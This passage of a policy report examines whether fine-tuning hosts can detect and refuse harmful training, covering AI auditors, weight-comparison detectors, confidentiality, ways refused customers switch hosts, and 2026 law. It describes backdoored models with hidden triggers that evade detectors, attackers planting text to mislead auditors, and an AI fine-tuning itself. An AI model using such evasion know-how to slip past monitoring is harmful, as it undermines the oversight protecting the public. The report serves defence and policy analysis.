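False alarms matter because most customers are honest. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, ten of them harmful. An auditor that catches 56.2 per cent of harmful jobs at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would flag about six harmful jobs and 100 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 19 would be right. Staff would have to examine every flagged job, or the provider would have to block about 100 honest, paying customers.

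Some of the study's false alarms had a basis. The auditor gave high scores to the Kashmiri model that sometimes failed to refuse and to a model trained on deliberately insecure code for teaching. It had less reason to suspect a model trained on protein data, which it mistook for false medical information.

A basic audit took several minutes and cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the training, so cost isn't a good reason to skip audits. However, the basic audit only examined the data and questioned the models, and it caught 20.3 per cent. Ten such audits would cost about $10, which is a small addition to OpenAI's prices but a third of the cost of the $30 Tinker run worked out earlier.

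The choice of auditor also matters. OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6 per cent with the same basic tools. Egler and colleagues chose Sonnet 4 over the larger Opus 4 because Opus 4's safeguards made it refuse to discuss some of the material. Models have improved a great deal since then, so a 2026 auditor would probably do better. Attackers can use better models too, and the team expects some attackers to plant text in the data to mislead the auditor.

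### Comparing the model before and after training

A provider always has the base model and, during training, the customer's adapter, so it can also compare the two for signs of harm. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step method, TRACE, that does this without running the model or reading the customer's data.

1. Train several copies of the base model on harmful answers, several on refusals and several on ordinary tasks.
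2. Subtract the base model's weights from each copy and average the changes, which gives one typical harmful change and one typical harmless change (refusals and ordinary tasks count equally).
3. Subtract the base model's weights from the customer's model and find the mixture of the two typical changes that best matches the result.
4. Calculate the harmful share of that mixture:

s = c ÷ (c + n)

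Here c is the amount of the typical harmful change in the mixture, and n is the amount of the typical harmless one. If c is 0.3 and n is 0.9, the score is 0.25.

Bao and colleagues report their results as AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen harmful model above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TRACE's average AUROC across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 in four settings. It scored 0.99 in a setting where the harmful and harmless models had learned from the same dangerous questions, but the harmless ones had learned to refuse them. Safety researchers also train on dangerous questions, so a provider that flagged everyone whose data contained them would block some of the people working on defences.

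Each base model needs its own reference copies, but four to eight copies of each of the three kinds gave close to the best results. That is 12 to 24 small training runs per base model, which a provider could easily afford even with more than twenty models in its catalogue.

TRACE did badly on models that behave normally until a hidden trigger phrase appears. It usually ranked them as safer than harmless models (AUROC 0.23). Adding reference copies with a similar trigger raised the AUROC to 0.72, but a provider would have to know roughly what kind of trigger to expect.

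*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares what happens inside the two models as they read 10 to 30 ordinary prompts, after filtering out changes that reflect only writing style. Parekh reports an AUROC of 1.000 and a false-alarm rate below 2.5 per cent, even when only 1 per cent of the training examples were harmful. Checking the models' answers for harm detected nothing until 7.5 per cent of the examples were harmful.

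Parekh's main tests used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters and one kind of harm, bad medical advice. The largest of the study's four models had 2 billion. When Bao and colleagues ran CANARY on their larger models, it scored only 0.66 to 0.73. This doesn't refute Parekh's result, because they were testing a rival to their own method and used different kinds of harm. But it shows how far a detector's score can fall outside its inventor's experiments, and nobody has yet run a similar outside test on TRACE.

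Other methods try to find out what a model was trained to do, instead of giving it one score. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to possible next tokens before and after training, to identify the subjects on which they changed most. It cites an earlier exercise in which teams searched for 52 biases hidden in a model, and some failed after tens of hours. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the two versions on a list of candidate tasks to find one that someone has poisoned. In its experiments, harmless training also changed the model in ways that were hard to tell from poisoning. Providers would face this difficulty on almost every job, because customers pay to have the model changed.

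Almost none of this evidence comes from reinforcement fine-tuning. Egler et al. and Bao et al. tested only supervised training, and Bao et al. leave reinforcement learning to future work. One of Parekh's four models had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a related method. For a Tinker run, an auditor would have to read the rollouts and their advantages instead of a finished dataset. The auditor might do well, since it would see directly which behaviour the customer rewards, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of this.

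### Confidentiality

Providers promise to keep customers' data private, which limits how they can look for harm. On Tinker, the customer owns the content, and Thinking Machines Lab promises never to train on it. The company calls privacy a guarantee "from day one" and has added encryption, private network connections and finer control over which of a customer's staff can see each project. Microsoft similarly promises not to train any model on the prompts and outputs of the models it hosts, though its content filter can screen them as they pass through.

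Encryption doesn't hide the data from the provider, because the GPUs have to work on readable tokens. The limits on monitoring therefore come mainly from contracts and from what customers will accept. Under Tinker's terms, the company may review content to check for abuse, but it can let only staff who need a customer's confidential data see it. The standard terms also bar customers from uploading health, financial or other legally protected information, although a company can negotiate different rules in an enterprise agreement.

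A provider's promise not to train on customers' content can make abuse harder to detect. Thinking Machines Lab promises not to use this content "to develop or improve our technologies". Read strictly, this would stop the company from using the harmful jobs it finds to improve an abuse detector. It would have to build its own examples, as Bao and colleagues did, and these may not resemble what real attackers send. The company can freely use technical records of how customers use the service, but those exclude the content.

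OpenAI instead offered half-price training to customers who shared their datasets, which it could use to improve future models. That may suit a company with little to protect, but it would be a bad deal for a customer like Bridgewater, which trained a model to make use of its investors' private judgement.

The detection methods differ a good deal in how much customer data they expose. The AI auditor in Egler and colleagues' study reads the customer's examples, whereas TRACE needs only the weights. A provider could run a check like TRACE on every job, pass the highest-scoring jobs to an AI auditor and let staff read only what the auditor flags. Staff would then rarely see honest customers' data. But jobs with hidden triggers that TRACE misses would never reach the auditor, so the provider would also have to audit some jobs chosen at random.

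Customers have an ordinary commercial reason to keep their graders private, since a grader can contain years of expertise. A provider could ask to see a grader only when a run looks suspicious. Tinker's standard terms don't expressly require customers to hand over a grader, but the company can suspend an account it reasonably believes is breaking the rules, which would give the customer a strong reason to cooperate.

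Providers could publish how many jobs they screened, refused and later reinstated without revealing anything about a particular customer, so confidentiality doesn't explain why these statistics are missing. The number reinstated would be especially useful because it would give outsiders a first estimate of how often the checks block legitimate jobs.

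## Could providers act as a chokepoint against harmful training?

A provider that spots a harmful job can cancel it at once, but the customer may simply start again elsewhere. A training host would be an effective chokepoint if it met four conditions:

1. Most people who want to retrain a capable model have to use a host.
2. The host can recognise a harmful job.
3. A customer whom one host refuses can't easily train the same model elsewhere.
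4. The host has a reason or a legal duty to refuse.

Hosts can partly meet the condition that they recognize harmful training. The best-equipped auditor in Egler and colleagues' study caught just over half of the harmful models, although these had all gone through supervised training. Whether hosts meet the other conditions depends mainly on who holds the base model's weights.

### Closed-weight models

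Anyone who wants to train Gemini 3.5 Flash has to go through Google, so a customer it refuses can't train the model elsewhere. The developer of a closed-weight model can also refuse everyone, as OpenAI is doing by closing its platform. OpenAI's reasons were commercial, and the closure shuts out honest customers along with any dishonest ones.

Microsoft still lets customers train OpenAI's o4-mini on its own platform, so a refusal to train the model holds only if both companies make it. Two companies can coordinate easily, though, and a government that wants to restrict a closed model has very few companies to contact. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think-tank brief, the US Secretary of Commerce told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals anywhere access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic then shut off access to the models,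 although IAPS doubts that existing law clearly covers remote use.

A customer who can't train a closed model can turn to an open-weight one, often with only a modest loss of quality. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) includes a July ranking from Design Arena, where people compare web apps made by two models without knowing which made which. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 led with 1,333 points, and the best open-weight model, GLM 5.2, had 1,275. If the points work like chess ratings, Sonnet 5 would win about 58 per cent of comparisons with GLM 5.2. The gap may be wider on other skills, including dangerous ones.

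### Where a refused customer can take an open-weight model

Many developers have copied Tinker's interface, so a customer refused by one provider can run the same training script with a rival host, on rented GPUs or on their own machines, if the model is open-weight.

Rival hosts make it easy for Tinker's customers to switch. According to Baseten's *Migrate from Tinker*, most Tinker code runs on its Loops service after one change to the installed software. The script still loads a library called "tinker", but Baseten supplies it. There are some differences, such as that Loops returns a checkpoint as a folder of files instead of a single archive, and that Baseten decides which layers of each model an adapter covers. Fireworks offers a migration guide and a calculator that compares its prices with Tinker's. Customers who build their agents with rLLM can switch between Tinker, Fireworks and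 their own GPUs by changing one setting.

Several groups have also written servers that accept Tinker's calls and run on the user's own hardware. In February 2026, Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) announced that SkyRL, an open-source training library, could run any Tinker script without changes. They wrote that moving a new training method between open frameworks otherwise takes days or weeks of engineering, if anyone does it at all.

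Twinkle's *Tinker Client* documents a similar server from the community around ModelScope, a Chinese platform for sharing models. Its example script fine-tunes a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on a server running on the same computer. The script sends the placeholder "EMPTY_API_KEY" instead of the account key it would send to Tinker, and no company checks who the user is or what the training is for.

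Google released its own version, OpenRL, as a research preview in June. Google's *Introducing OpenRL* (2026) describes a server that runs on a Mac, Nvidia GPUs or a cluster in Google's cloud, and works with Tinker's cookbook. A user can test a script on a laptop and then point it at the cluster. OpenRL trains only LoRA adapters so far.

OpenTinker is only a partial substitute for Tinker. The current version that Zhu and You describe still relies on a service for training and sampling, which it reaches through calls like Tinker's. Their method for running many adapters in one batch on the user's own GPUs is a design for a future backend.

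Thinking Machines Lab asked for copies of this kind in November 2025, when it invited outside developers to submit projects and suggested, among other things, "a clean self-hosted implementation of the Tinker training API". SkyRL's announcement came three months later. The request makes commercial sense, since customers take less risk in writing code for an interface that other companies and open-source projects also support. But such copies also make it easier to get around a refusal by Tinker.

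If Tinker expels a customer for breaking its rules, the customer loses any adapter they haven't downloaded. A careful misuser would download a checkpoint every few training steps and lose very little.

### What a refusal costs

If every host refuses, the customer has to run the model on rented or owned GPUs, and the cost depends mostly on the model's size. The table gives a rough estimate based on two bytes per weight, one copy of the model for sampling and one for training, and GPUs with 192 gigabytes of memory, like Nvidia's B200. The daily rent is based on $4 per GPU per hour.

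| Base model | Parameters | GPUs for two copies | One day's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 1 | $96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20 billion | 1 | $96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 3 | $288 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 9 | $864 |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 21 | $2,016 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 59 | $5,664 |

Compressed weights would lower these numbers, and the working memory that training needs would raise them.

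If a provider refuses a job on one of the smallest models, the customer may pay less by running it on rented GPUs. Based on Huynh's estimate of Tinker's mark-up on small models, the $30 questionnaire job on gpt-oss-20b would take $8 to $15 of rented GPU time.

Staff time can cost more than GPU rental. Fireworks advises customers who compare its prices with renting GPUs to include set-up, maintenance, idle capacity and failed attempts. Fireworks gains from this comparison, but the advice is sound. If an engineer costs $100 an hour and needs three working days to get a self-hosted server running, the labor costs $2,400, far more than the rent for a small model. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, three days of rent would add about $17,000, and setting up a model spread over 59 GPUs would probably take longer than that.

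Some customers couldn't do the work themselves, since even Zhang never solved VERL's memory errors. But coding agents are making the necessary skill less scarce. Google's OpenRL, for example, includes a recipe in which several AI agents run experiments in parallel to find good settings and improve the reward for a database-query task.

A refusal therefore most hinders beginners who want to train very large models, and least hinders experts working with small ones. This is useful because the largest open-weight models are generally the most capable and so the most worth protecting. But a refusal by one host matters little while others offer the same model, so closing off the largest models would require every host that offers them to refuse the same customers.

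Hosts could check new customers against the names of those other hosts have refused. They could do this with private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) suggested the technique for a related problem, customers who divide a large training run among several cloud companies.

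Sharing would also spread mistakes, because most of the jobs an automated auditor flags would probably be harmless. If hosts shared every flag, an honest company could lose access to every host because of one false alarm. Hosts would therefore have to share only cases that a person had reviewed, and give customers a way to appeal.

### Does a host have a reason to refuse?

A host has some reason to refuse harmful jobs. One job brings in little money, often less than $100, and a widely reported case of misuse could drive away large customers who care about the host's reputation.

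However, a host that screens pays for audits and reviewers, and it loses honest customers who resent the intrusion or are wrongly flagged. Most of the benefit goes to the people whom misuse would have harmed. A competitor that screens less has lower costs and can advertise greater privacy.

Hosts also try to move legal responsibility to the customer. In its terms for Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab accepts no liability for the models customers create. Customers agree not to use the service to develop a model that breaks the law, and to cover the company's losses from claims about their training. These terms protect Thinking Machines Lab well when an honest customer makes a mistake, but a criminal is unlikely to pay, so it still has some reason to look for criminal use.

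These incentives probably lead hosts to do some screening, but less than the public would want, which is the usual argument for a legal duty to screen.

### Know-your-customer rules for compute providers

Banks have to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require the same of companies that rent out AI chips.

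Their argument starts from the enormous amount of computing that the most capable models need, which most developers rent. The provider already counts each customer's chip-hours for billing and can convert them into a total number of calculations. It can also cut a customer off at any time, whereas a government can't switch off a chip once it has been exported. Under their proposal, the provider would verify customers who use more than a set amount of computing, keep records, and report anyone who matched the government's high-risk profile. Heim and Egan later supported a starting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

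#### Fine-tuning jobs are too small

The scheme would miss almost all fine-tuning. A rough calculation for the questionnaire job shows by how much. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, and sampling takes about two. The job trains on about 37 million tokens over its 20 steps and processes about the same number in sampling. On Inkling, which uses 41 billion of its 975 billion parameters for each token, this gives

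- training: 6 × 41 billion × 37 million ≈ 9 × 10¹⁸ operations
- sampling: 2 × 41 billion × 37 million ≈ 3 × 10¹⁸ operations

or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ in all. A single Nvidia H100 could do this in under four hours at its top speed. A customer could run about eight million such jobs before reaching the threshold.

Even very large reinforcement runs might stay below 10²⁶ operations. Reflection's four-week run for Beam would have reached that number only if each of its GPUs had worked throughout at about four times an H100's top speed.

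Egan and Heim set the threshold high to spare developers who aren't building the most advanced models. They wanted to identify those training a frontier model from scratch. Removing the safeguards from an existing model takes only a tiny fraction of that computing, because the model's developer has already done the rest.

A lower threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because harmful and harmless fine-tuning jobs can be the same size. The provider still couldn't infer a job's purpose from the amount of computing it uses.

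#### Privacy, burden and foreign hosts

Heim and Egan argue correctly that their volume-based scheme needs no sacrifice of privacy, because providers already have the billing records. But a fine-tuning host has to look at the training data, the rewards or the finished weights to learn anything useful, so a know-your-customer rule for these hosts would raise the privacy problem that their scheme avoids.

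The trade group i2Coalition (2024) objected even to a US government proposal to check the identities of foreign customers only. It argued that providers would probably have to collect information from every American customer too, to work out who was foreign. It also complained that companies faced large fines and possible criminal penalties without a clear standard for showing they had complied.

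Heim and Egan accept that strict American rules could also push customers to hosts in less regulated countries, and recommend that the United States persuade other governments to adopt similar rules. In 2023 this was mainly a worry about countries with large data centres. The problem is worse for fine-tuning, because a foreign host needs only a few dozen GPUs to offer fine-tuning of even the largest open-weight models.

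Some misusers would pass an identity check with a front company or a stolen identity, but the check would still make misuse harder and give investigators a name and a payment record to start from. Hosts could limit the burden by checking customers more strictly for larger base models. A customer training a 4-billion-parameter model could sign up with an email address and a card, while one training a model with trillions of parameters would have to prove their identity and explain their purpose. The strictest checks would then apply where self-hosting is hardest and misuse could do the most damage.

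### The law in December 2026

#### The 2024 proposal on identity checks

The American proposal closest to Egan and Heim's scheme is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a draft rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports. Its two main provisions would require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer, and to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

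Fine-tuning hosts might have fallen under either part. The draft defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, which includes a 20-step reinforcement job. It also allowed the Commerce Secretary to define a reportable model by the computing power used to pre-train it, so a small job on a very large model could have required a report.

It is less clear whether a service like Tinker would have counted as a cloud company. The draft covered services on which customers can run software they choose. Tinker's customers run their programs on their own computers and can only call a few fixed operations on the company's GPUs, which suggests that Tinker would not have counted. But the bureau also wrote that it meant to include every service that gives customers access to hardware they don't control, which describes Tinker well.

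The draft also exempted the foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies, so a customer could have avoided the checks by signing up with one of them.

The bureau does not appear to have finalized the rule. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the end of the comment period in April 2024 as the latest step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy of the document from March 2025, also lists it as proposed but not enacted. The proposed requirement to report AI training was based on Biden's 2023 order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks were based on an order from January 2021.

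#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A newer American rule restricts who can use advanced chips remotely. It aims to stop customers from getting around export controls through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), says the rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that use controlled chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

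The rule could affect a fine-tuning host that rents GPUs abroad and has Chinese customers. Whether it applies depends on where the customer's company is based and how much computing it uses, so it doesn't cover an American or European customer who trains a model to do harm. A job as small as the questionnaire run is also unlikely to count as significant.

The rule adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. This may make it harder for foreign hosts to expand, because a new host in one of these countries would have more trouble getting the chips it needs to offer the largest models.

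#### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress is considering whether to give the bureau clearer powers over cloud services. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. The previous month, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) had announced a Senate version that McCormick, a Republican, introduced with Ron Wyden, a Democrat.

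According to IAPS, the Senate version covers companies that rent out bare computing but not managed platforms. Under this version, the bureau could stop a Chinese company from renting GPUs to train a model, but might not be able to stop it from training on a service that runs the GPUs for it. IAPS recommends adding services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate an artificial intelligence model", which would clearly include Tinker, Fireworks and Bedrock. The House version already appears broad enough to cover them.

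Either version would let the government restrict access only for a short list of countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Neither would require a host to look for harmful training by anyone else.

#### Rules for people who modify models

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a customer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification.

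Few fine-tuning customers will come near this limit. Thinking Machines Lab pre-trained Inkling on 45 trillion tokens, which is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the same rule of thumb. The limit is a third of that, about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 300,000 questionnaire jobs. It makes sense for deciding who should write technical documentation, but it's a poor guide to danger because a model can lose its safeguards with very little training.

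California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, also uses a computing threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It places duties on the developers of those models, not on companies that host someone else's fine-tuning.

None of these measures requires a host to examine what its customers are training a model to do. In late 2026, a host may have to refuse a customer because of sanctions or where the customer's parent company is located, but whether it screens for dangerous training is largely its own choice.

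### Could hosts enforce a ban on AI that acts on its own?

One idea for making AI safer is to allow only tools, meaning systems that respond to a person's requests and don't carry out plans by themselves. To enforce such a rule, training hosts would have to recognise and refuse customers who were training a model to act on its own.

Multi-turn training is fairly easy to recognise. The customer's program sends sampling requests that grow longer with each turn. In the training data, text that the model wrote alternates with tool outputs, which the program excludes from the loss. Software could detect this pattern from the request lengths and loss masks, without reading the text.

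The same pattern appears when a customer trains a model to play Twenty Questions, to tutor a simulated pupil, or to ask permission before every action. In the last case, a program would play the person and give permission during training, and the customer could later remove the permission step. Whether the deployed model acts on its own depends on the software around it, which the host may never see.

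Customers could still build agents if providers refused all training with tools, because some models are already trained for agent tasks before release. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, trained Inkling on such tasks and varied the tools so that the model would work in many different systems. In RSIGym's tests, changes to the harness alone helped far more than changes to the training data alone.

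Hosts could limit the length of the tasks that customers train on. OpenAI's public service nearly did this, because the model answered each prompt only once. But a customer can divide a long task into single steps. For example, the prompt could describe the state of a software project after ten commands, and the grader could score the model's choice of the eleventh. Enough of these examples would teach the model to do the whole task, and each one would look to the host like an ordinary question and answer.

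Hosts that refused to support agent training would also give up one of their main products. Fireworks publishes recipes for training agents. rLLM runs on both Tinker and Fireworks, and its developers promote it for training agents with more than ten command-line coding tools. If only one host refused this work, it would lose customers to its competitors, so a ban would need a law covering every host. Even then, customers could turn to self-hosted software such as Google's OpenRL, which its developers built with agent training in mind.

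A narrower rule that every training account must belong to an identified person or company would be easier to enforce. AI agents can already run training jobs, as Inkling did when it fine-tuned itself through Tinker. Egan and Heim suggest that compute providers make sure their customers are legitimate legal entities, so that an AI system can't obtain computing power for itself. Checking identity when someone opens an account would help prevent this. The account's owner could still give an agent the key, but the provider would know who was responsible for what the agent trained.
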